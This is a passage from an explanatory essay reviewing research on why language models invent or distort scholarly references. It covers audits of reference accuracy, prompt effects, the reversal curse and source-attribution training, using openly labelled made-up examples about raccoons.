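Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them outright. Models probably do mostly distort real references, but the 6.0% figure is much too low an estimate of the share of failed references that were invented, because an invented title can easily resemble a real one.

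Suppose a real paper from 1996 were called "Habitat selection by black bears in a bottomland hardwood forest" (this title is made up too). Of the 11 different words in this title and the invented raccoon paper's title, 8 appear in both, which earns 44 of the 60 points for the title. The matching year adds 20. The total of 64 would class the raccoon paper as a near miss, a corrupted version of the bear paper, although the model might have assembled it from common phrases without drawing on the bear paper.

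Naser's own spot check, described earlier, is consistent with this. If its results hold for all the failed references, about 60% refer to a real work and up to 40% do not. Distortion is still the more common failure, as it was in Niimi's experiment, where 68 of the 85 faulty references referred to a real paper.

Distant chimeras made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's failed references and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, compared with 1% to 3% for nearly all the other models. Only 75 of GPT-5-mini's 406 failures scored 65 or more. GPT-5-mini failed less often than any other model in the audit, but its failed references were much more likely to be inventions.

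More recent results come from Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*. They gave GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, the abstracts and details of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. They ran every request twice, with the model set to reason either a little or a lot before answering. On the higher setting, software matched 84.8% of the references to a real work, but only 71.7% of all the references had fully correct details, so at least 13% named a real work and got something wrong. The software labelled another 8.5% possible matches and found no acceptable match for 6.8%. If the possible matches are real works, 6.8% is a rough upper estimate of outright invention.

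### Does the request cause the invention?

A model usually gives a reference, real or invented, because someone asked for one. Naser goes further and calls invented references "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", because none of the 3,030 control answers contained a formal reference.

However, the control prompts told the models not to cite anything, so a model would have scored zero no matter how much of the literature it had memorised. The software that searched the replies was also deliberately strict. It required at least two of three signs: an author with a year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. It would have missed a passing mention such as "Harwick (1996) found that raccoons prefer swamps".

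*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compares 36 academic-style documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot under different citation requirements. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. Davis and Mahmoud conclude that the structure of the task matters, not just the difficulty of the topic. The sample is small, but the result suggests that dropping the demand for references can move the errors into the text, where they are harder to check.

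Zhao and colleagues ran a larger comparison, in which they put the same 144 questions to four models in five ways. The baseline prompt asked for a paragraph with five references. A second version restricted the references to a span of years ending in 2025, typically five years long. A third asked for a survey of the literature, organised by approach, with eight references. A fourth told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, and the last combined all three changes. Software counted a reference as existing if it closely matched a database record:

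| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Recent years only | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| No claims about training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All three | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The absolute figures are somewhat low, since a hand check found that some real papers had not been counted, but the differences between rows are informative. The limit on years lowered the figures the most. The models kept to it, with at most 2.6% of references outside the allowed years, but most of the papers they cited could not be found. The wording of the request changed the result, probably by directing the models to the papers they had learned least well.

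The survey request is harder to explain by memory alone. Claude Sonnet supplied about 1.9 existing references per question when asked for five and 3.8 when asked for eight, so it evidently had more real papers available than it used for the shorter list. A survey may leave more room for famous works that are only loosely related to the question, and Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the references supported the text. For Qwen, a smaller model, the survey request reduced the number of existing references per question from about 0.4 to 0.1.

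### When a known paper breaks the rules

A request can also rule out the papers a model remembers best. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. In this field, many of the best-known papers appeared at conferences. The prompt required every field to be filled in, including volume and pages. Niimi ran both models with reasoning and with little or none:

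| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper disguised as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Without reasoning, the models mostly broke the rule and listed real conference papers. With reasoning, they followed the rule far more often, but they also passed off more conference papers as journal articles and invented more papers (for GPT-5.2, the rise in inventions was small enough to be due to chance). One model listed "Autoformer", a NeurIPS conference paper, as an article in the journal IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering and added a volume, an issue and page numbers. Niimi argues that the paper is so widely cited that the model must have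 memorised where it appeared. If so, the model gave the wrong source because it was asked for a journal article, not because it lacked the right one.

The invented papers tended to be of a kind that could easily exist. Of the 57 that the two models produced with reasoning, 25 were surveys or reviews, such as an imaginary review of "privacy-preserving knowledge distillation" in IEEE Access. Adding a word or two to any topic makes a survey title, and a journal with a very broad scope could have published it.

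Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 much more than Niimi implies by presenting these results as a trade of honest rule-breaking for distortion. By subtraction, about 65% of its references were real journal articles with reasoning, up from about 12% without. The articles were already in its memory, but it needed reasoning to retrieve them. Reasoning also raised the number of GPT-5.2's references with fully accurate details from 140 to 166 out of 250, whereas Gemini's fell from 158 to 123.

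### Missing knowledge

Xu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Naser's. They found that neither longer lists nor the search and reasoning setting consistently changed the share of invalid references, so they conclude that the failures come from a basic limit in the models' "bibliographic knowledge" rather than from how people ask.

Their repeated runs support this. They gave each model the same request several times and calculated a stability score, which is 1 minus the ratio of different titles to total references. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones, meaning it often repeated the same real papers but almost every invalid title was new. DeepSeek V3.1 showed a smaller gap, at 0.58 and 0.23. This pattern is consistent with models recalling real references from memory and filling the remaining places with whatever combination of names and words comes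 up.

But every request in that audit demanded a full list, so the models had places to fill whether or not they could recall enough papers. Naser's control banned references, which left no places to fill. The two results do not conflict, because the audit is good at revealing gaps in memory, while Naser's control shows only that a ban on references works. A model invents a reference only when it has a place to fill and nothing reliable to put there, so the invention is both prompt-induced and a failure of knowledge.

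Missing knowledge can also mean either that the parameters hold no usable trace of a suitable paper or that the model fails to retrieve a trace they do hold. Mobini and colleagues kept the model and prompt the same and increased only the amount of reasoning, which raised the average share of matched references from 78.3% to 84.8%. The extra reasoning added nothing to the parameters, so some of the failures at the lower setting must have come from poor use of what was already there. Mobini and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may partly reflect a shift towards more famous papers.

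The direct test would vary both the topic and the demand for references. Researchers could ask for papers on a famous topic and an obscure one, such as raccoons in general and raccoon densities in marshes since 2020, and either demand three papers or let the model give as many as it can, including none. If invention depended only on the demand, it should nearly vanish for both topics once the model was free to stop. Of the experiments here, Niimi's comes closest to this because it let the model leave fields blank, but GPT-4.1 made little use of that option where it mattered. One of its invented papers, on tabular data, has no volume or page numbers but still has four authors, a year, a title and a journal.

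## Does a correct answer make its references more likely to be real?

Most of the studies so far checked references without grading the answers that came with them. A smaller group graded both and found many correct or partly correct answers with invented references, but little sign that a model's correct answers have better references than its wrong ones.

### 160 farming questions

The most detailed of these tests, by Zuccon and colleagues in 2023, used GPT-3.5. The researchers gave it questions written by crop growers and agricultural scientists and asked for evidence with each answer, such as research papers, magazine articles or Wikipedia pages. The team's agricultural scientist then compared its answers with existing ones. He or she found 13.1% fully correct, 37.5% partly correct and 49.4% wrong. One wrong answer recommended 2,4-D, dicamba and glyphosate against sowthistle, a weed that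 resists two of these herbicides and, in parts of Australia, all three.

In 14 of the 160 answers, ChatGPT gave no references, often because it said it didn't know. The other answers contained 450 references, of which 385 (86%) did not exist. Of the 65 that did, 85% were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess from the question, such as "Powdery mildew" for a question about powdery mildew in mung beans.

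The scientist then checked whether 50 of the 65 real references contained what ChatGPT had claimed. Zuccon and colleagues don't explain why the other 15 were left out. They had counted a reference as real if they found a matching title, without testing the web address, while the second check covered only references that "existed online". Perhaps the scientist could not open or identify the other 15. Wikipedia pages made up about the same share of both sets, so the team probably didn't exclude one type of source. Even if all 15 had fully supported ChatGPT's claims, the total would have been only 20 of the 450 references.

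Of the 50 references, 39 gave no support, 6 gave partial support and 5 gave full support. None of those 5 came with a fully correct answer (3 of the answers were wrong and 2 were partly correct). Partial support could be thin. When asked whether high pH reduces the productivity of grain crops, ChatGPT answered yes and cited a Wikipedia page that explains soil pH in detail but gives no direct evidence about crops.

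Zuccon and colleagues did not compare the share of real references in correct and wrong answers. However, they did report how good the answers were for each level of support, which gives a rough comparison:

| Grade of the answer | Share of all 160 answers | Share of the 50 real references |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 13.1% | 18% |
| Partly correct | 37.5% | 44% |
| Wrong | 49.4% | 38% |

If real references were equally common in good and bad answers, the two columns would be about the same. Real references were slightly more common in the better answers, but part of this difference probably comes from the 14 answers without references. If the scientist graded all 14 as wrong, then 44.5% of the answers with references were wrong, and the remaining gap of about six points could easily be chance in a sample of 50.

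### Later tests, mostly in medicine

Medical researchers have checked both a model's answers and its references several times. Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to fake it*, took 20 questions from 20 published articles and invited each article's author to grade ChatGPT's answer. The 17 who responded found five major and seven minor factual errors.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots how common four diseases are in the United States. They accepted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the figure they had found in government statistics or the literature. One chatbot, ChatGPT-3.5, gave no references.

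Knee, Campbell and colleagues published two tests of ChatGPT in 2025. *Investigating the Accuracy and Consistency of ChatGPT* asked GPT-3.5 about ruptured Achilles tendons, and *An Assessment of the Accuracy and Consistency of ChatGPT* asked GPT-4o mini about broken collarbones. Four surgeons or trainee surgeons graded the answers in each test.

The last column counts distorted references as real:

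| Study | Model and date | Quality of answers | References to real works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel and colleagues | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Median score 60% (17 answers) | 18 of 59 (31%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, late 2023 | 76% correct (42 answers) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Google Bard, late 2023 | 50% correct (42 answers) | 51 of 65 (78%) |
| Knee and colleagues, tendons | GPT-3.5, February 2024 | All 16 partly right, partly wrong | 35 of 47 (74%) |
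| Knee and colleagues, collarbones | GPT-4o mini, August 2024 | All 42 partly right, partly wrong | 15 of 128 (12%) |

Averages like these can't show whether the two scores rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 30% of its references are real, and every answer has the same number of references. If a is the share of real references in correct answers and b the share in wrong ones, then

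0.5a + 0.5b = 0.3

If a and b are both 30%, knowing that an answer is correct doesn't help predict whether its references are real. But a could also be 60% and b zero, or the reverse. Distinguishing these cases requires checking, for each reply, both whether the answer is correct and whether the references are real.

The same limit applies to a larger February 2025 audit of five chatbots by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, half of the 250 replies were acceptable, but no chatbot gave a fully accurate reference list, and the references were on average 40% complete. The researchers designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which may have made the answers worse than usual. The models were also old, even for the time. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning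 inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, from November 2022.

### Same grade, different references

Knee and colleagues do report results for each reply, but every reply got the same grade, so there are no better and worse answers to compare. The references varied widely even among replies with the same grade. In the tendon test, the number of fully correct references in a reply ranged from none out of three to four out of four. The share of references to real works fell from 74% to 12% between the two tests. The grade is coarse, though, covering everything from a single slip to a mostly wrong answer.

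The reply with four correct references was about recovery with and without surgery. It wrongly stated that patients treated without surgery had more complications and returned to work faster, which contradicts the papers it cited. Correct references therefore didn't guarantee a correct answer.

The clearest example of the opposite comes from newer models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, researchers asked three chatbots 20 questions in December 2025 and requested references after each answer. A dermatologist rated every DeepSeek answer five out of five for accuracy. DeepSeek supplied references in 17 replies. Two of those replies contained hallucinated references (invented, or wrong in at least two key details), probably one of six in one reply and one of five in the other. The references in the other 15 replies all passed.

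The researchers conclude that high accuracy can occur alongside higher rates of hallucinated references. The two DeepSeek replies show that the combination happens, but the comparison between models is less clear:

| Model | Mean accuracy, out of 5 | Hallucinated references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5.00 | In 2 of 17 replies with references |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 4.60 | None in 20 replies |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.35 | Up to 25% of a reply's references, in 10 replies with references |

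According to the paper's summary, DeepSeek had the higher rates, but Claude did worst in the paper's statistical ranking, which covered the nine questions with complete data. Claude's answers were also the least accurate. The team used the chatbots' public websites with default settings, so some references may have come from web searches.

Outside medicine, *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models without search on life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Seventeen practitioners supplied 168 reviews and found inaccurate or misleading information in 37% of the responses. On questions that required citations, some models invented up to 40% of their citations.

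The practitioners found no invented citations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Nova Premier or GPT-4.1, yet these models differed widely in accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 2.81 out of 4, the second-highest of the 11 models, while Claude scored 2.25, tied for second-lowest. The reviewers saw too few citations to conclude that any of the four never invents them, and Donaldson and colleagues estimate that the models could still invent up to roughly 10% of their citations.

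In the test by Zhu and colleagues, however, ChatGPT-4 gave better answers and better references than Bard. So across these studies, the more accurate model did not always have the better references. Even if it had, that would not show whether a single model's correct answers have better references than its wrong ones.

A good impression of an answer doesn't help much in judging its references either. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers judging answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed false citation details without help. One noticed only because the errors were in that researcher's own name. When given a list of possible errors, at least five of them found false details.

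### Familiar and obscure topics

Correct answers may still have more real references on average, because answers and references both tend to improve on familiar topics. Zhu and colleagues compared two common diseases, hypertension and diabetes, with two rare ones, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and laryngeal cancer. ChatGPT-3.5 was right 72.7% of the time on the common diseases and 15.0% on the rare ones. Bard's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 35.0%, and ChatGPT-4's from 81.8% to 70.0%, though chance could explain the drops for Bard and ChatGPT-4.

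References follow a similar pattern, as Linardon and colleagues found when they moved from depression to less familiar disorders. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites Algaba and colleagues, who found that 90% of the real references that models produced were to papers in the most-cited tenth. On a very well-covered subject, models can get both the facts and the references right. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* reports no invented pages or studies among the links that four chatbots gave, although some links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had stopped working.

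In a set of questions that mixes familiar and obscure topics, correct answers should therefore have more real references, even if correctness makes no difference within any one topic. A fair test would ask one model many questions about one subject and compare the references in its correct and wrong answers. None of these studies did that on a useful scale.

### What an invented reference means for the claim

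The chatbot in the raccoon example correctly answered that raccoons live mostly near water, then cited a made-up paper by Harwick and Osterman. The reference doesn't support the answer, because there is no study behind it, but it doesn't count against the answer either. Nobody has found that raccoons avoid water, and Tesky's account supports the claim whether or not the chatbot can name it. A reader who became more confident on seeing the reference should go back to their earlier level of confidence.

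Models invent references for both true and false claims. In the collarbone test by Knee and colleagues, GPT-4o mini consistently answered that surgery brings faster recovery and fewer bones that fail to heal. The literature supports both points, but the model invented nearly all its references. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* describes a test on migraine prevention in which ChatGPT also produced convincing studies for drugs that have no role in treating migraine. Only 34% of its 115 citations were to real papers.

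How much an invented reference should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often it accompanies false claims than true ones. In terms of odds:

odds the claim is true, after = odds before × P(invented reference | true claim) ÷ P(invented reference | false claim)

Say a model invents a reference for 60% of its true claims and 80% of its false ones (these numbers are only for illustration). Finding that a claim's reference is invented then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.75. A reader who was 99% sure that raccoons live near water should now be 98.7% sure, while a reader who was only 70% sure of a claim about an obscure subject should now be about 64% sure.

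A zoologist who has studied raccoons for years can usually name at least one real paper about them, so one who could only invent a paper would seem not to know the subject. But a language model can learn where raccoons live from many texts that cite no papers, so its failure to name a real one is much weaker evidence that its answer is wrong.

An invented reference matters more when part of the answer depends on it. Suppose the chatbot had added that Delacourt (2003) counted 84 raccoons per square kilometre in city parks (both the study and the figure are made up). The general claim that raccoons do well in towns has support elsewhere, but the figure has no known source, so the reader should ignore it unless a real source confirms it.

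One bad reference is also a reason to distrust the others in the same reply. In the tendon test by Knee and colleagues, either all of the references were fully correct or none were in 11 of the 16 replies. If the 16 correct references had been scattered at random among the 47, this would have been true of only about six replies. The sample is small, but the errors seem to cluster within replies.

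Readers often can't tell how well the training data covers a topic, but an invented reference is a hint that coverage is thin. For basic facts about raccoon habitat, the hint hardly matters. If the question was about raccoon densities in marshes since 2020, the reader should check the densities as well as the references.

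## Why can a model know a fact without knowing where it is written?

A large language model's training text probably contains thousands of statements that raccoons live near water, in encyclopedias, school websites, hunting guides and advice on protecting dustbins. Few of those texts cite a scientific paper. The full reference for Erik Fritzell's 1978 paper on prairie raccoons appears mostly in the reference lists of other work on raccoons. The model therefore gets much more practice with the fact than with the reference, and the way training works widens the gap.

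### Repetition

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on factual questions varies with repetition in its training data. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the main name in the question and the main name in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of the questions right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. These counts overstate how often the facts themselves appeared, because only 33% of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

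Two checks suggest that questions about rarely mentioned things are not simply harder. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the model had rarely got them right even with the documents included.

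The same count could be made for a reference. The relevant documents for "Where do raccoons live?" are all those that mention raccoons along with woods, marshes or towns, but for "Who studied habitat use by prairie raccoons?" they are only the few that mention the subject along with Fritzell's name. This fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1's references were more accurate for more-cited papers. *Predictable Confabulations*, a 2026 paper, combines model size and topic frequency in a single formula for predicting factual recall.

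*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that newer models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, with a gap of about 5 percentage points, but were much worse at recalling the rare facts they had stored. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated from older models that a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rarest questions, which suggested that smaller models never store the answers. Given the newer result, a model that can't produce Fritzell's reference may still hold some trace of it, which would also help explain why GPT-5.5 gave more real references when Mobini and colleagues let it reason for longer.

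### Many right answers, one right reference

An answer about raccoon habitat can be right in many wordings, while a reference has only one correct set of details. Information theory measures the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Suppose there are 8 kinds of habitat and 100 million scholarly works (both numbers are only for illustration):

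- One of 8 habitats: log₂ 8 = 3 bits
- One of 100 million works: log₂ 100,000,000 ≈ 27 bits

A user who asks about raccoons would accept more than one answer to either question. If 4 of the 8 habitats are right, naming any of them takes 1 bit, but if 500 of the works would support the answer, naming any of those takes about 18 bits. A model answering from memory needs more than 18, because it has no catalogue of real works to choose from, and most strings that look like references match no work.

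The details multiply the chances of error. Suppose a model gets each of six fields (authors, title, year, journal, volume and pages) right 90% of the time, and that errors in one field have nothing to do with errors in another. The chance that the whole reference is correct is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

This is also an illustration, and real errors are less regular. The share of fully correct references would be 90% if all the errors fell in the same references, but only 40% if no two errors fell in the same one. Niimi also found that models recall some fields far better than others, and the least accurate field limits how many references can be fully correct. If a model gets the volume right 30% of the time, at most 30% of its references can be fully correct, however accurate its titles are.

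Readers also tolerate loose wording in a fact more than in a reference. Someone who reads that raccoons live in "woods by rivers" rather than "bottomland forest along streams" has still learned where they live, but if a reference paraphrases the title that loosely, the source may be impossible to find.

### Passages without labels

Ordinary training does not label each passage with the document it came from, and most web pages don't include a full reference to themselves. A scientific paper has its title and authors at the top, but the finding may come thousands of words later. By then, the title may no longer be in the stretch of text that the model is training on.

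If the missing label is part of the problem, adding one should help. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using 100,000 short documents about imaginary people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people and had its own label, made from the first letters of their surnames. For example, one document stating that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams had the label "bro-goo-aus-joh".

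The team trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the labelled documents. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite a label, and tested it on the other half. The software restricted the model to existing labels, so it could cite the wrong document but not invent one.

The position of the label made a large difference. When Khalifa and colleagues put it once at the beginning or end of a document, the model learned the facts but could rarely name the right document. They suggest that the model had learned to connect the label with the whole document instead of with single facts. With the label after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers, or about 42% of all questions.

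When the team copied facts into other documents, the model's answers improved but its citations did not. A copy in another document trains the model further on the fact but not on the original label. This copying resembles the raccoon case, in which thousands of pages repeat a field study's finding without naming the study. Citations did improve when the team reshuffled the sentences within each document and kept its label.

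When random eight-digit numbers replaced the surname labels, correct answers rose to 95.9%, while correct citations fell to 39.8%. Khalifa and colleagues think it is harder for a model to connect facts with numbers than with pieces of names. If so, volume and page numbers would be similarly hard to connect with facts.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to cite from memory, but the conditions were easy. The facts were simple and invented, each belonged to one document, and the model was small. Labelling every sentence also increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Putting the label once at the end of the document worked reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document. This added less to the training but made every answer longer.

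### Citing real documents from memory

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved the test to real documents. They trained models further on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents that the models could not have seen before. They used each document's title as its label, which is closer to what a reader wants from a reference.

They compared several ways of connecting facts to titles. The simplest, "passive indexing", puts the title at the end of each chunk of text. In "active indexing", another language model writes practice material about the documents. Some of it names a title and asks about the contents, and some of it states facts and then cites the titles they came from. The results below are for Qwen-2.5 7B, a fairly small open model, with GPT-4.1 for comparison. Answer scores are out of 100, and the citation columns give the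 percentage of citations that named the expected document:

| Training | Papers: answers | Papers: citations | Fictional documents: answers | Fictional documents: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training on the documents | 65.9 | 0.6% | 24.2 | 0.9% |
| Title at the end of each chunk | 65.7 | 2.4% | 24.8 | 2.4% |
| Practice from title to fact | 65.6 | 23.6% | 30.3 | 12.6% |
| Practice from fact to title | 66.5 | 30.8% | 29.1 | 21.6% |
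| Practice in both directions | 66.6 | 32.6% | 31.9 | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 93.0 | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

On the scientific papers, answer accuracy stayed almost the same from the first row to the fifth, while correct citations rose from under 1% to nearly 33%. The model learned little new science, but it learned to connect the science it already knew to the papers' titles.

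GPT-4.1's row looks like the raccoon conversation, with very good answers and no correct citations. Its answer scores need some care because GPT-4.1 graded the answers to these questions, including its own. The 0.0% for citations doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 invented every reference. A citation had to name the one paper behind the question, so a different real paper that supported the answer would have counted as wrong. Huang and colleagues also could not restrict GPT-4.1 to titles in the collection, as the software did for the trained models.

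GPT-4.1 did much better on questions about Wikipedia articles, where 23.0% of its citations supported the claim. Easily guessed titles probably helped, as in the farming test by Zuccon and colleagues. A model asked for a source on raccoons could guess that Wikipedia has an article called "Raccoon", but could not guess the title of Fritzell's paper that way.

In another test, Huang and colleagues took the model that had seen titles at the end of each chunk and trained it on the same documents many more times. Given a document's full text, it then named the title 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%. Given only a question and its own answer, it named the right title 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%. The model had learned which title follows a particular text, but this was little help in finding the source of a fact. With practice in both directions, the two figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

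Good guessing doesn't explain the whole improvement. Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles in the fictional set by how closely they resembled each question and its answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. Even where the title gave little help, about 40% of the citations were correct.

In the main tests of the method, no model got more than 41% of its citations right on any type of question. Restricting the output to known titles rules out invented references, but the model can still cite the wrong real document. The original collection had about 390 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the practice material added 2.75 billion, about seven times as many. A large model's training data runs to trillions of tokens, so preparing practice material for all of it at that ratio would be very expensive. To reduce the cost, Khalifa and colleagues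 suggest labeling only sources known to be reliable.

### From a claim back to its source

Practice from fact to title worked better than practice from title to fact, and the difference was much larger for a smaller model. Qwen-2.5 3B cited scientific papers correctly 17.6% of the time after fact-to-title practice, compared with 3.0% after title-to-fact practice. A model can evidently learn "this paper reports X" without being able to name the paper when given X.

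Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found an extreme version of this problem. They trained GPT-3 further on made-up facts about imaginary people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each test fact appeared in 30 wordings but always in the same order. The model then answered new questions in both orders:

| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
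|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When models were trained on sentences that put the name before the description, prompting them with the description did not make the right name any more probable than a random one. Larger models and more data did not help. The models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the failure comes from what training stores in the parameters.

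Berglund and colleagues saw something similar with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked to name the child of those parents, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This may be because most texts that mention the two are about Cruise, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data.

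Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things come up constantly and most rarely, so a rare fact may appear in only one order. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

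Later work has found more remedies for the reversal curse, so it is not a fixed limit of language models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success with ordinary next-word training after a change to the training data. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied why some remedies work in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models to fill in hidden words, which sometimes included the name at the start of a fact. Reverse accuracy on the imaginary celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment rose from near zero to 86.4% for one kind of model and 45.0% for another. It was 0% when the starting name was never hidden.

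Even the successful models seemed to store each fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse, and found that the two were no more closely related than other pairs of facts. Their test would have missed a complicated relationship, but the result suggests that a model needs separate training to go from claim to source.

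Academic writing provides some of that practice. Many sentences give the source in brackets after the claim, rather than starting with "Fritzell (1978) found". A model could learn from them to follow a claim about prairie raccoons with "Fritzell 1978". But the title, journal and pages are in the reference list, far from the claim, and journals that use numbered citations don't even put a name beside the claim. The model may therefore learn the surname and year from one place and have to recall the rest from another.

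The comparison with the reversal curse has a limit. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a proper reverse question. Mary Lee Pfeiffer has only one famous son, but many papers report that raccoons live near water, so a model that names one of the others instead of Fritzell's has not failed. The user's request is therefore easier than Berglund and colleagues' test, although the model still has to get from the claim to a real paper.

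### The texts behind an answer

So far, "source" has meant a text that states the fact, but the texts that led the model to its answer (the answer's provenance) can be different. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for 5,415 facts, using an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data.

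Their method, TrackStar, starts from the way training works. Each passage pushes the parameters in some direction, towards values that make that passage more likely. TrackStar calculates this direction for a training passage and for the answer, corrects both for effects common to many texts, and scales them to length 1. The influence score is their dot product:

influence = direction(passage) · direction(answer)

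A score near 1 means that training on the passage pushes the parameters almost exactly the way training on the answer would. For each fact, Chang and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring passages and asked two questions about them. A separate program judged whether any of the ten stated the fact. The team also gave the finished model one extra training step on each passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. They did the same for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, which searches by meaning:

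| Method for choosing ten passages | Facts with a passage that states them | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the model's answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact had less effect (+0.52%) than those TrackStar chose (+0.90%).

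Some of the influential passages could help a model guess the answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. That passage could not support the answer, though it could strengthen the connection between an Ethiopian name and Ethiopia. For a question about Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other passages were just noise, such as a podcast listing that came up for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

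Similarly, pages about mink and muskrats might help shape a model's answer about raccoons in marshes. Even a perfect list of the pages that influenced the answer could then be useless to a reader who wanted evidence about raccoons.

The results depend on how one measures influence. Removing a passage and retraining the model from scratch would test this directly, but it would take far too much computation at this scale. A single extra training step at the end may miss passages that taught the model a common fact early on. The two kinds of text did overlap more as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in current models, but it remains a research problem. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) finds that the examples identified as influential are relevant on average but don't always have the property in question.

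Common facts are also harder to trace to a source. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so that the only possible sources are the documents that state them. Tracing a fact to those documents became less accurate when the training data contained redundant or distracting texts. A common topic such as raccoon habitat has plenty of both. When thousands of pages each contribute a little, there may be no single source.

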